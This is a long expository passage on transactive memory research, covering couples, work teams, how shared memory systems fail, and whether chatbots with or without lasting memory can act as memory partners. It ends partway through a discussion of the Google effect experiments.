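# Human-AI transactive memory and what happens when the trusted partner is wrong

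## What a transactive memory is

Transactive memory is a system in which two or more people divide knowledge between them and each keeps track of what the others know. Most couples who live together have one. One partner might pay the bills and know when the car insurance runs out, while the other drives on holidays and knows the way. Neither learns the other's half, because asking takes less effort than remembering. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the idea in 1985 and later summarized it as "You just have to remember who knows it" in Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*.

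Researchers have since extended the idea from couples to work teams and, more recently, to AI assistants, which many people now consult much as they would a well-informed partner. But someone who has left a subject to a partner knows little about it, and so has difficulty noticing when the partner's answer is wrong. To judge whether a machine can fill the partner's role, we need the definition of that role from research on people.

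A transactive memory system consists of the partners' separate memories and the communication that lets each partner draw on what the others know. Like a single memory, it can be studied by how it takes information in (encoding), keeps it (storage) and gets it back out (retrieval). Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel (1985) set out this account in *Cognitive interdependence in close relationships*. Nineteenth-century social theorists had often written as if a group had a mind of its own, but psychologists had dropped the notion by the 1980s. Wegner and his colleagues admitted that they were near dangerous ground, since mentions of the group mind had dwindled to "a smattering of wisecracks", but their account does not require a group mind separate from the members' own.

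### Topics, details and locations

The system Wegner and colleagues described in 1985 uses three kinds of information. Higher-order information is the topic, lower-order information is the detail within that topic, and location information is who holds the detail.

In the car insurance example, the couple are Ana and Ben, and the topic is "car insurance". The details are the policy number, the renewal date and the sum the couple must pay towards any claim. The location is the fact that Ana looks after the insurance. When Ben dents the bumper, he recognises an insurance matter, remembers that Ana looks after insurance, and asks her. He uses the topic and the location without needing the policy number. The topic and the person who goes with it make up an entry in Ben's directory, which is his record of who knows what.

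A directory takes little effort to keep because one entry gives Ben access to everything Ana has learned about insurance. But the entry doesn't help him judge her answers. If Ana misremembers the renewal date by a month, Ben's entry is still correct, because insurance is Ana's subject, and he has no details of his own to check hers against.

The word "directory" comes from computing. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, pointed out that some computers share memory in the simplest way possible, by reading from and writing to the same storage. Human brains have no such connection. People are more like separate machines that each hold an abbreviated, regularly updated list of what is on the others. Wegner took the comparison further in a paper of his own, Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, and drew from the design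 of computer networks three processes that a group needs if its shared memory is to work:

- **Directory updating** is learning who knows what. Ben hears that Ana has started handling the home insurance too, and widens her entry.
- **Information allocation** is getting new items to the person who should hold them. A letter from the insurer arrives, and Ben puts it on Ana's desk without reading past the letterhead.
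- **Retrieval coordination** is planning how to find an item in a way that takes advantage of the directory. Ben asks Ana before he starts going through the drawers.

These processes reinforce one another. *Transactive Memory Systems* (Argote and Ren, 2012), a commentary on why some firms adapt better than others, describes the loop in working groups. A member who answers questions on a subject becomes known for it, so colleagues send that person new material on the subject, and the person becomes more expert. In this way, a small early difference in knowledge, or merely in who answered first, can grow into a settled division of labour.

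Some researchers shorten all this to "a shared understanding of who knows what". In *Transactive Memory Systems*, a review of the field, Lewis and Herndon (2011) objected that this definition covers only the structure of the system, omits its processes, and would include a group whose members all know the same things. Two flatmates with identical knowledge gain little from knowing what each other knows. On Lewis and Herndon's account, members must hold different knowledge and share an understanding of who holds what, and this understanding and the system's processes must keep changing each other as the group works. Their account also includes what the 1985 chapter called integrations, which are ideas new to the whole group that emerge when members combine knowledge they had held separately.

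### Where directory entries come from

Wegner and colleagues listed the cues people use to build a directory of what a partner knows, since few people ever test the partner's knowledge.

People rely on stereotypes to guess what a stranger knows, using sex, age and other visible categories. In a 2003 experiment by Hollingshead and Fraidin, cited in Lewis and Herndon's review, people inferred a partner's knowledge from gender stereotypes and divided up the work of remembering accordingly.

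Partners can also negotiate an entry. Whoever agrees to do the bills becomes the couple's source on money from then on. Such an entry records a duty, and the person who took it on may at first have been no better with money than the other.

Another factor is perceived relative expertise, which develops as people get to know each other and talk about themselves. Someone who learns that a partner likes the zoo may infer that the partner knows about animals. Because the judgement is a comparison, someone who knows nothing about a subject may also rate almost anyone as more expert.

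Access to information is the last source on the list. The partner to ask about Saturday's party is the one who took the phone call about it, talked about it longest or spoke to the host most recently. Wegner and colleagues noted that scientists do the same when they cite whoever found something first, studied it longest or reported on it most recently.

All of these signs suggest that someone probably knows a thing, but they don't confirm it. Close partners do arrive at similar directories. When Wegner and colleagues asked both members of a couple which of them was more expert in each of seven fields, the two agreed on 5.52 fields on average, compared with the 3.5 expected from guessing. Strangers, who could only compare themselves with a typical person of the opposite sex, agreed on 4.04, which is a little better than chance and about what one would expect if they relied on stereotypes.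 The questionnaire measured only agreement, so a couple could agree that he knew more history when in fact she did.

### The couples experiment

Those questionnaires were part of an experiment that remains the best-known test of the theory in couples. It was based on the idea that if partners already have an unspoken division of memory, a new division imposed from outside should interfere with it. Strangers have no such arrangement, so an imposed one might even help them.

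Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 heterosexual dating couples through posters at Trinity University in San Antonio, Texas. All had been dating exclusively for at least three months. On average they had been close for almost twenty months and met on six or seven days a week, though only 21% lived together. Some couples did the memory task together. For the others, the experimenters paired each person with someone of the opposite sex from a different couple.

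Each pair studied 64 sentences, printed four to a card, with thirty seconds for each card and no talking. Every sentence contained an underlined word or phrase to remember and showed which of seven categories the item belonged to: science, food, spelling, alcohol, history, television or psychology. One of the alcohol sentences, for instance, explained what Midori is. For some pairs, the experimenters decided beforehand which person would be the expert in each category for the day. They copied these divisions from ones that earlier participants had reported in questionnaires, so that the split would resemble a real couple's. The remaining pairs received no division.

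All the pairs expected to be tested together. But after the pairs had spent five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the experimenters separated the partners, and each person wrote down as many items as they could recall. A pair's score was the number of different items on the two lists combined.

| Mean items recalled per pair | No categories assigned | Categories assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Dating partners | 31.40 | 23.75 |
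| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Without a plan for dividing the task, partners remembered almost four more items than strangers. With a plan, partners remembered over six fewer items than strangers and over seven fewer than partners without one. Strangers did slightly better with a plan than without one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The article by Wegner and colleagues gives two sets of means for the strangers. It uses 27.64 and 30.14 when comparing strangers with partners, but 25.43 and 30.78 a few lines later when comparing strangers with strangers. The first pair, which is in the table, is probably right. Dividing the difference between two means by its t statistic gives the standard error, which should be similar for all four comparisons. With the means in the table, it is between 2.1 and 2.2 items for all four, but using the second pair raises it to 4.5 for the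 comparison between strangers.

The partners' advantage without a plan only just reached significance, on a one-tailed test (one that counts a difference only in the predicted direction), and the authors called it "not particularly robust". Each condition had only about fifteen pairs. The evidence that the imposed plan hurt partners' recall is much stronger. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that couples have something that a new plan can disrupt, but weaker evidence that it helps them remember.

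It is harder to say what the plan disrupted. Partners with an assignment each remembered 13.66 items on average, compared with 18.90 for partners without one. This drop does not seem to come from partners covering more of the same ground. Across the whole experiment, a pair's two lists had about five items in common and about 23 that appeared on only one list, and the two numbers rose and fell together from condition to condition. Wegner and colleagues then looked at which items were forgotten, using the 21 pairs with complete data. Partners did reliably worse than strangers only on items in their own field that the experimenters had also assigned to them, recalling 17% of these compared with strangers' 28%. This is surprising, because the couple's own arrangement and the assigned one agree on those items. Wegner and colleagues suggested that spelling out an unspoken role may disturb it,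 as a tennis player's stroke falters under analysis. But they had not predicted the pattern, and they called it preliminary.

They could rule out some more ordinary explanations. Partners with an assignment did as well on the jigsaw as everyone else, so the instruction had not put them off. Wrong answers were equally rare in all conditions, which counts against a difference in willingness to guess. The length of the relationship made no difference, at least among couples this young.

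Because everyone took the test alone, the experiment bears on encoding, which is what people take in when they sit beside a partner and expect to be tested with that partner. It did not test asking a partner for information, the part of transactive memory that matters most in daily life. It also could not show a couple remembering something together that neither would have remembered alone. Barnier, Klein and Harris took up this difficulty much later in their review of the research on couples, *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups* (2018). They named two problems that Wegner's theory had left open: whether to study the individual or the group, and how to measure a genuine group effect when one occurs.

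### Measuring the system in groups

Most later research moved from couples to teams, largely because organisations wanted to know whether the idea could improve work. In the founding study, *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995), Liang, Moreland and Argote taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone recalled the procedure and built a radio in a group of three. People who had trained together stayed in the same group, while those who had trained alone joined a new one. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

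Training together shows people who is good at what, but it also lets them get to know and perhaps like each other. Liang and colleagues therefore filmed the groups and analysed the tapes for social as well as cognitive explanations. They concluded that group training had helped mainly by fostering a transactive memory system. They inferred this system from how the groups behaved, without examining the members' directories directly.

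The signs they used became standard. Specialization is the tendency of members to remember different parts of the task. Credibility is how much members trust one another's knowledge, and coordination is how smoothly they work together. Filming every team is impractical outside the laboratory, so Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, developed a 15-item questionnaire to measure the three signs. She tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of business students and 27 teams from technology companies. Much of the later work on teams uses this scale or a similar one, and in 2011 Lewis and Herndon reported a consistent positive relationship between transactive memory and team performance.

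Lewis and Herndon's review explains how the scale is easily misread. Specialization, credibility and coordination are signs of a transactive memory system, not its components, and none is enough alone to show that one exists. A group can coordinate well for other reasons. Argote and Ren give the example of a production routine, which sets out the steps for assembling a product regardless of who performs them. Workers who follow it may work together smoothly without knowing what their coworkers know. A transactive memory system can be inferred only when all three signs appear together, because it is then hard to see what else would have produced the combination.

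The scale also doesn't test whether trust is deserved. High credibility means that members trust each other's knowledge, so a team could score well while relying on a colleague who is mistaken. Other researchers have treated accuracy as a separate measure. In *Transactive memory in organizational groups* (2003), Austin studied mature, continuing groups and combined four components: the amount of knowledge in the group, its degree of specialization, consensus (whether members agree about who knows what), and accuracy (whether they are right). The model that Brandon and Hollingshead proposed in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* also separates accuracy from sharedness, so a group may be high on one and low on the other.

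### Neighbouring ideas

Cognitive offloading is the use of anything outside the head, such as a shopping list or a chatbot, to reduce mental work. Relying on a partner is one form of it, and Wegner and colleagues described each partner as cultivating the other as an external memory aid. They added that in doing so the person becomes part of a larger system, which distinguishes transactive memory from other kinds of offloading. A shopping list contains only what its owner wrote on it, whereas Ana will read the insurer's letter, notice that the terms have changed and remember it without Ben doing anything. She also keeps a directory of what Ben knows, and asks him when she needs the way to the coast. Offloading can run in one direction only, but in a full transactive memory each partner has a directory of the other. How far software meets that description is disputed.

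Transactive memory depends on partners remembering different things, unlike ordinary shared memory, in which both remember the same event, such as a wedding. The partners still need some knowledge in common, since without it they could hardly agree on what counts as an insurance matter. Most of all, they need to share the directory of who knows what. Storing the same detail twice duplicates effort, but it lets one partner correct the other's mistake. Partners who divide the work thoroughly save that effort but lose the ability to correct each other.

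Trust is the idea most often confused with transactive memory, partly because credibility is one of its three signs. People can trust each other completely without having divided up responsibility for knowledge. They can also hold accurate directory entries for people they do not trust. For example, a buyer may be sure that the seller knows what is wrong with the car. A directory entry covers only what someone knows, not whether they will share it or do so honestly. Wegner studied couples, so he had little reason to worry about this. Lewis and Herndon observe that research on transactive memory has tended to assume that members want to share what they know for the good of the group. They cite work by Jarvenpaa and Majchrzak arguing that experts whose goals conflict may withhold useful knowledge.

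## How transactive memories fail between people

Suppose Ben asks Ana when the car insurance is due for renewal. She may not know, because she threw the letter away without noting the date. The couple then has a missing item, which is knowledge that nobody in the system holds. Or she may confidently name a date that is a month too late, and Ben may copy it into his calendar. The couple then has a false item, which is something untrue that one partner supplies and the other takes as knowledge.

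People usually discover that an item is missing when they ask for it. When Ben hears "I don't know", he rings the insurer. A false item is harder to notice, because people stop looking once they have an answer. If Ben asks the right person and gets the wrong date, he may learn of the mistake only when he tries to claim on a lapsed policy.

### Knowledge that nobody can reach

In their 1985 chapter, Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel listed "pathologies" of transactive memory, most of which concern access to knowledge. One is extreme differentiation, in which partners have divided their knowledge so thoroughly that they share too little. If Ben knows nothing about insurance, he may not realise that Ana needs to see a letter about the "no-claims bonus", or be able to ask her a sensible question. The reverse problem is duplication, in which both partners learn the same things, which wastes effort and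 can leave other subjects to nobody. A partner may also die or leave. Ben would still know that Ana dealt with the insurance, but he could no longer ask her.

Partners can also fail to recall something that one of them learned. People who recall together usually remember less than the same number of people working alone, once researchers combine the solo lists and remove duplicates. *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that this loss was robust across 185 comparisons with 19,492 participants. One explanation is that each person recalls things in their own order, and hearing someone else's order disrupts it. Couples may be an exception, since Luo and colleagues cite studies in which neither young nor older couples showed the loss.

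But closeness may also lead partners to forget the same details, so that neither can remind the other. *Couples share a unique form of contagious forgetting, new research suggests* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment in which one person selectively recalled some details of an event. That person's romantic partner then tended to forget related details, while strangers did not.

### The item each partner leaves to the other

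Information can be lost even when both partners have accurate directories. Suppose Ana looks after insurance and Ben looks after holidays, and an agent tells them both on the phone that they must register their trip by Friday for the travel cover to apply. Ana thinks this is part of planning the holiday and Ben thinks it is part of the insurance, so each leaves it to the other and neither registers the trip in time.

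Neither Ana nor Ben learns the deadline, because each expects the other to. They could agree that Ana handles insurance and Ben handles holidays, and still disagree about whether this deadline is an insurance matter or a holiday matter. If both had treated it as insurance, Ana would have learned it and Ben would have known to ask her. If each had thought it was their own job, both would have remembered it, with some duplicated effort.

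What people learn depends on what they expect their partners to learn. In *Cognitive Interdependence and Convergent Expectations in Transactive Memory*, Hollingshead (2001) used a laboratory experiment to study how pairs divide knowledge. According to Lewis and Herndon, whether pairs divided up the learning depended on whether the task gave them an incentive to remember different or similar information. Dividing the work saves effort only if each partner correctly predicts what the other will learn.

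Information can also be lost after someone passes it on. *Slippage in the System* (Pearsall, Ellis and Bell, 2008) quotes an earlier warning by Hollingshead that people may give information to the "wrong" member, who isn't responsible for it or knows too little about the subject to remember it. The sender then stops thinking about the information, and the recipient soon forgets it.

### Confidence in what the partner knows

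In their 1985 chapter, Wegner and his colleagues also described problems other than access. Some pairs have unfounded confidence in what they know together, and a person can have a "feeling of knowing" about things that only the partner knows. Psychologists use that phrase for the sense that one knows something even though it won't come to mind. The feeling is part of metamemory, which is knowledge about what one knows, does not know or could find elsewhere.

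Ben might feel reasonably well informed about the car insurance because his partner, Ana, knows the policy. When a friend asks whether it covers a rental car, he says yes without asking Ana, even though his confidence comes from being able to ask her.

The chapter also describes how partners mislead each other. Suppose Ana once guessed aloud that the policy covers rental cars. A year later she is unsure and asks Ben, who says he thinks it does. He is repeating her guess, but neither remembers that. Ana now believes two people know the policy covers rental cars, although nobody has read that part of it. One of them would have needed a source mark, a record of where the information came from, to avoid the mistake.

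### A directory that everyone shares and that is wrong

In *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, Brandon and Hollingshead named three properties that can change as a group's system develops. Accuracy is how correctly members perceive one another's expertise, sharedness is how similar their pictures of the system are, and validation is how much they take part in it. They consider a system to be at its best when all three are high, a state they call "convergence".

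Carla, Dev, Erik and Fay run a hypothetical bakery whose work covers five subjects: ovens, suppliers, staffing, the website and tax. Each person has a directory with one entry per subject. The directories are identical and everyone follows them, so sharedness and validation are both high. Everyone has Dev down for tax because he used to work in a bank. But Fay is the one who knows about tax, having done her parents' returns for years. She has never mentioned it, and she assumes that a former banker knows more than she does. Sixteen of the twenty entries are correct, and the four for tax are wrong.

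The bakery buys a delivery van, and Carla asks Dev whether they can reclaim the tax on it. He tells her, wrongly, that they can. Erik has doubts and asks the others whether Dev is the right person to consult. Carla and Fay both say yes. Their agreement reassures him, but it gives him no new evidence about the tax on the van.

Suppose that Erik had listed Fay as the person to ask about tax. Seventeen entries would be correct, but the directory would no longer be fully shared. Erik would ask Fay, hear a different answer from Dev's, and have a reason to look up the rule, which would expose the mistake. So a more fully shared directory can make a wrong entry harder to find.

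Brandon and Hollingshead's model also helps locate the mistake in Dev's case. In their model, members build, evaluate and use task-expertise-person units, which link a task to the expertise it needs and to someone who has that expertise. Dev does know about banking, but his colleagues wrongly assumed that someone with banking experience could answer a tax question.

Even if the directories converged, so that all four listed Fay for tax and everyone consulted her, she could still be wrong about vans, just as Ana can be wrong about a renewal date.

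### Evidence on wrong entries

Pearsall and colleagues tested what happens when team members misstate their expertise to one another. They put 276 management students into 69 teams of four, and each team defended a region against enemy forces in a computer simulation. Each member controlled different vehicles and had different knowledge about the enemy. The researchers looked for errors in the three processes that Wegner had taken from computer networks, including directory updating, where members misstated their own expertise, and information allocation, where they sent information to someone who could not use it.

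Teams whose members more often misstated their expertise tended to perform worse. The correlation was −.37, so these errors accounted for about 14% of the variation in performance. Sending information to the wrong person was almost unrelated to performance (−.05). Errors in asking for information were too rare to analyse. Misstated expertise may matter more than misdirected messages because a misdirected message causes one problem, which the recipient may notice and correct, whereas a mistaken belief about who knows what can misdirect many later messages and questions.

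Pearsall and colleagues also measured how accurately members understood one another's roles. Misstatements were associated with a less accurate understanding. After the researchers accounted for that accuracy, misstatements explained only 3% of the variation in performance, which is consistent with the idea that they do harm by giving members a wrong picture of the team. The study can't confirm this, because the researchers did not control which teams made errors. Less capable teams may have both described themselves badly and played badly.

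Earlier researchers had assumed that a group could correct such mistakes by talking them through, but Pearsall and colleagues concluded that members do too little to challenge claims of expertise in subjects other than their own. In the bakery, someone who bakes bread all day would probably object if Dev claimed to be the expert on ovens, but would have less reason to question his claim to be the expert on tax.

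People may also form a wrong entry even when no one has misstated anything, for instance by relying on gender stereotypes, as participants did in Hollingshead and Fraidin's 2003 experiment. Craig's *Transactive memory and gender stereotypes* drew a similar conclusion from word-recall and general-knowledge tasks, in which the directories of pairs and larger groups seemed to rest partly on such stereotypes. These findings don't establish how often the resulting entries are wrong.

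The division of work can then make a mistaken directory entry come true. Fraidin and Hollingshead (2005), in *I Know What I'm Doing*, proposed that a stereotype can start a loop in which a reputation for expertise brings a person more work on a subject, and so more expertise. The result then appears to confirm the stereotype. If colleagues hand every computer problem to the youngest man in the office, he may well become good with computers, while a colleague who was better at the start gets less practice. Several years later the directory might be accurate, even though the group initially chose the weaker candidate.

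### When a member leaves

A correct belief about who knows what in a group can become wrong when a member is replaced. Lewis, Belliveau, Herndon and Keller studied this in 2007 with laboratory groups performing an assembly task. Some groups stayed together, some had one member replaced, and others were made up of people who had not worked together before. Kush (2016) recounts in *The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems* that the groups with one replacement did worst, even worse than the completely new groups, which had no shared system to draw on.

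The members who stayed had kept their old division of work and assumed that the newcomer would fill the departed member's role. A completely new group had to work out its own division. According to Lewis and Herndon, who both worked on the study, the poor performance came from errors in how the group shared knowledge, not from gaps in what it knew. Some groups with a new member were coached to pause and reflect on what the group now knew. These groups stopped relying on the old division and performed better than groups whose membership had never changed.

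In Kush's experiment with 68 groups of three people building circuits, replacing a member hurt groups with a strong transactive memory less than groups with a weak one. Kush had expected the opposite, because members of groups with a strong transactive memory depended more on each other. The weak groups did worse after a replacement unless their members changed roles, in which case they did better.

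The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether an established system makes a group more vulnerable, but in both, reconsidering who should do what helped some groups recover. In another experiment, with 109 groups of four, Kush, Argote and Aven compared groups that communicated mainly through one central member with groups that had no central member. The centralised groups did worse while membership was stable but better after a member was replaced, mostly because they made much more use of the channels they had. A change of members therefore seems unlikely to do the same damage to every group. The danger is greatest when people keep using the old directory without finding out what the newcomer knows.

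### When a partner's error becomes one's own memory

A false item may also change what the listener remembers. Psychologists call this the social contagion of memory and have studied it with an experimental design from 2001. A participant and a confederate, who secretly works for the researchers, look at pictures of six household scenes and then take turns naming objects they remember. In the original design, the confederate names 36 objects, six of which were not in the pictures. Working alone, the participant then lists what was in the scenes. Participants often include objects that only the confederate mentioned.

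*The influences of partner accuracy and partner memory ability* (Numbers, Meade and Perga, 2014) tested whether people would notice if the partner was wrong much more often. In the first experiment, 72 students studied each scene for fifteen seconds. The confederate then named objects, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% were not in the scene. The researchers counted how often participants later recalled the same twelve absent objects. Half of these were typical of the scene, such as a toaster in a kitchen, and half were less typical.

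| Share of the partner's objects that were false | Typical absent objects recalled | Less typical absent objects recalled | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 6% | 15% |
| 33% | 51% | 25% | 38% |
| 66% | 49% | 29% | 39% |
| 100% | 45% | 19% | 32% |

People sometimes recalled absent objects without any suggestion, but a misleading partner more than doubled the rate. A partner who was wrong every time had about as much influence as one who was wrong a third of the time. Participants' ratings of their partner's credibility did not differ reliably with the partner's accuracy, and neither did their willingness to work with the partner again if $50 depended on that accuracy. With eighteen people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, participants had seen the scenes themselves, so a partner who got nothing right should have been fairly easy to recognise.

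Seeing that a partner had a poor memory did little to stop participants from adopting the partner's errors. In a second experiment, participants watched the partner do very badly on a related memory task and still adopted the false objects. In a third, watching the partner fail a practice round of the same task reduced participants' errors when they later had to recognise objects, but not when they had to recall them. Numbers and colleagues suggest that people generally assume a partner is informative and is remembering as accurately as possible.

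Explicit warnings seem to weaken the social contagion of memory without reliably removing it. In *Explorations in the social contagion of memory* (2002), the effect persisted when experimenters told participants that the confederate's answers might give them false memories. Numbers and colleagues cite other experiments in which warnings reduced false memories.

A close relationship can make the problem worse. *Social Aspects of Discussions Affect Capitulation and Susceptibility to False Memories* (French, 2021) used a technique that shows two people different versions of a film on the same screen at the same time. The viewers sit side by side and believe they have watched the same thing. They discuss some of the details that differed, then each takes a memory test alone. People often reported details from the other person's version instead of their own. In an experiment with 64 people, they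 did so more often after talking to a romantic partner than to a stranger.

This difference might reflect trust, familiarity or the way couples talk to each other. In another of French's experiments, people were more open to a partner's false suggestions when led to think that the partner could see better than they could, and less open when led to think that the partner could see worse. People therefore take some account of a partner's reliability when they have an obvious cue, even though Numbers and colleagues found that they largely ignored the partner's actual mistakes.

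These experiments differ from everyday transactive memory because both people had seen the event, or thought they had. Ben has never read the insurance policy, so he has no memory of it that could conflict with Ana's answer. In this respect, the participants were better able than he is to resist an error. But they were recalling minor details in a laboratory, so they had less reason to be careful than someone making an insurance claim.

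Partners can also correct each other. Ross, Spencer and colleagues (2008), in *Collaboration reduces the frequency of false memories in older and younger adults*, compared pairs who remembered together with the combined answers of people who had worked alone. The pairs reported fewer true items but also fewer self-generated false memories. In both age groups, partners helped each other discard errors as they talked. In the contagion experiments, by contrast, the confederate was there only to introduce errors. Partners with overlapping knowledge may therefore catch many ordinary mistakes.

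### Why groups still benefit on average

These failures don't mean that people would generally do better without a transactive memory. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023) describes a 2010 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, in which DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compared transactive memory with shared mental models, which are team members' common understanding of their work and one another's roles. Both predicted better team performance, but transactive memory was the stronger predictor. *Transactive Memory Systems in Context* (Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) later used meta-analysis to examine how the setting, including national culture, affects how these systems develop and how well teams perform. By then researchers had studied many kinds of team and task in many countries.

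A correlation does not establish that transactive memory improves performance, since members of a team may come to trust one another because it is succeeding. The experiments that train some groups together and others apart are stronger evidence of cause, because the researchers decide which groups get the chance to develop a transactive memory system.

A team that benefits on average can still make serious errors. It gains a little each time someone asks the right colleague and gets a correct answer, but it can lose much more on the rare occasion when everyone accepts a false one. Average performance does not show how often this happens. The kind of work also matters. Lewis and Herndon cite Skilton and Dooley's argument that people who repeatedly do creative work together may exchange less information and settle too quickly on a poor solution.

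Many of the laboratory tasks also reveal mistakes quickly. If group members wire a radio or a circuit wrongly, it does not work, which gives them a reason to question whoever told them how to do it. The bakery, however, could reclaim the tax on its van and hear nothing until an audit several years later.

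## Whether a machine can be a memory partner

Ben could upload the policy to a chatbot and ask it, instead of Ana, whether the policy covers rental cars. The chatbot can answer in seconds, and he can ask again next month without having learned anything about insurance. This may feel to Ben much like having a partner who looks after the subject, but researchers disagree about whether a chatbot is such a partner.

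If a chatbot is a partner in the same sense as Ana, four decades of psychological findings on how people divide knowledge should apply to it too. If it is closer to a notebook, only some of them will.

### The argument that it can

The argument starts from three claims about the user:

1. The user keeps a directory entry for the machine. Ben knows that the chatbot can explain insurance terms, just as he knows that Ana handles the renewal.
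2. The user stores less because of this entry. Ben doesn't memorise the rules on rental cars, because he expects to be able to ask again.
3. The user retrieves knowledge by asking. Ben types a question in everyday language and reads the answer.

In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Sparrow, Liu and Wegner proposed that the processes that tell people what their friends know also let them keep track of what a computer holds and how to find it.

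Even if all three claims are true, they may not be enough to make the machine a partner. The owner of a cookbook knows that it contains a pancake recipe, doesn't learn the quantities, and looks them up when making pancakes, yet few people would call the book a partner. Supporters can reply that a chatbot, unlike a cookbook, can hold a conversation. It can ask Ben which country he plans to drive in and adjust its answer, and Wegner's definition of transactive memory includes communication between partners. This reply is much stronger for today's chatbots than for the computers of 2011.

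### What is missing on the machine's side

Critics object that the three claims cover only Ben's half of the relationship. Ana also keeps a directory of what Ben knows, whereas many machines keep no such record of their users. According to *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a core problem for mixed groups is how members represent one another's specialised knowledge and skills. Without some record of what Ben knows, a chatbot can't refer a question back to him. But designers can add one, and Gupta and colleagues cite researchers who argue that AI agents need a model of their human teammates. The objection therefore applies more to particular products than to machines in general.

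Machines also accept no duty to remember. When Ana took on the insurance, she became answerable for it. Ben can reproach her if she lets the policy lapse, which gives her a reason to be careful. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, think AI could serve a team well as a memory store by recalling past decisions and helping members find out who knows what. They also hold that an AI system cannot bear responsibility for harm, and that people should therefore sign off on consequential decisions. Ben can still set a software reminder for every March, and it may well be more dependable than Ana. But if it fails to appear, he can reproach only the developer or himself.

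Ana can also negotiate with Ben, by refusing to take on the holidays as well or offering to swap them for the bills. A chatbot will usually accept whatever Ben gives it. When it refuses, it follows rules that its developer wrote for all users and can change without asking him. Gupta and colleagues describe AI agents as "designed systems" that may also serve their designers' goals, such as profit, but add that employees also work towards goals that someone else has set. Having such goals therefore doesn't rule out partnership, but it gives Ben a reason to ask whose interests the chatbot serves.

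Some of these objections are stronger than others. Couples often build their directories without negotiating anything, and someone can become the person to ask about a subject without ever agreeing to it, so requiring negotiation or duty would exclude many ordinary human partnerships. The need for a directory on both sides is harder to dismiss, since Lewis and Herndon's account requires members to share an understanding of who holds what.

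### Four examples

The conditions give different results for a library, a search engine, a chatbot that forgets each session and an assistant with lasting memory of the user.

| Condition | Library | Search engine | Forgetful chatbot | Assistant with lasting memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has a directory entry for it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User stores less because of it | Probably | Some evidence | Some evidence | Probably |
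| User retrieves by asking | Only through a librarian | In part | Yes | Yes |
| It keeps a directory of the user | No | No | During a session | In part |
| It accepts a duty to remember | Its staff do | No | No | No |
| It can negotiate who holds what | Only through a librarian | No | During a session | In part |

A library's staff have a duty to look after its books, but they owe that duty to the public, not to Ben in particular. A librarian who knew him well might become his memory partner in the full sense, but the library itself would not.

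A search engine may keep a history of what Ben has looked up. That history isn't a directory of what he knows, because people mostly search for things they don't know. The search engine's operator could use it to guess his interests, but would have trouble working out which questions he could answer for someone else.

A chatbot that forgets each session can do more while the session lasts. Ben can tell it that he knows the roads and only wants help with the ferry, and it will leave the roads to him. The next day he still remembers what the chatbot can help with, but he has to tell it again what he knows, so they never settle on a lasting division of knowledge. Some developers choose this design. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) gives the example of the YPS AI Agent, an assistant for young peacebuilders that keeps nothing after a session ends. In a conflict zone,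 a phone full of past conversations could endanger its owner at a checkpoint.

Other assistants had lasting memory by late 2026. Tech and Social Cohesion distinguishes the chat history, which is the raw transcripts, from the "memory", which is a profile of the user that the assistant has built up. The profile might include the user's job, their children's names and a worry they once mentioned. Most major chatbots let users download their conversations. Google and Meta let people import chat files from other services, while Anthropic's Claude accepts a summary of what another assistant had in memory.

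Such a profile contains facts about Ben, which is not quite the same as a directory of what he knows. An assistant might have a record that he has two children. A directory entry would add that he knows their shoe sizes, so the assistant could ask him for them. The assistant may be able to infer some entries. If the profile lists Ben as an electrician, it can assume he knows the basics of wiring and skip them when he asks about it. People also infer what a colleague knows from their job, and such inferences can be wrong, as when the bakery assumed that a former banker understood tax.

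An assistant with lasting memory may also hold information that nobody else has. If Ben tells it the policy number and throws away the letter, he loses the number when he closes his account. He would then be in much the same position as someone whose partner has left.

Moving to another service creates a subtler problem, because users may assume that the new assistant knows things they chose to leave out. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, has built a tool called Selective Memory, which flags sensitive conversations in an exported file so that the user can remove them. Suppose Ben removes everything about his health, including a nut allergy, and later asks the new assistant for a recipe. The assistant seems to know him well, so he may assume that it knows about the allergy.

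The assistant with lasting memory comes closest of the four to being a partner. It can hold details that Ben lacks, and a division of work he sets up in one conversation can carry over to the next. But it cannot answer for its mistakes as Ana can.

### Do people store less when a computer will store it?

The claims about the user are easier to test than the claims about the machine. Much of the evidence comes from studies of computers and search engines, beginning with four experiments that Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published in 2011. Their results became known as the Google effect, people's tendency to forget information they expect to find again online.

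| Experiment | What participants did | What the researchers found | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answered easy and hard trivia questions, then named the colours of words | Computer words slowed people down, especially after hard questions | Whether people think of computers when they lack an answer |
| 2 | Typed trivia statements, expecting the computer to save or erase them | People recalled fewer statements if they expected the computer to save them | Whether people store less |
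| 3 | Typed statements and learned whether the computer had saved or erased each one | People recognised the erased statements better | Whether people store less |
| 4 | Typed statements that they believed the computer would save in named folders | People recalled folder names better than statements | Whether people remember locations |

Experiment 1 used a version of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and try to ignore its meaning. If something has already brought the internet to mind, the word "Google" should be harder to ignore, so naming its colour should take longer. The experiment therefore tests whether people think of computers when they are stuck, and doesn't test their memory.

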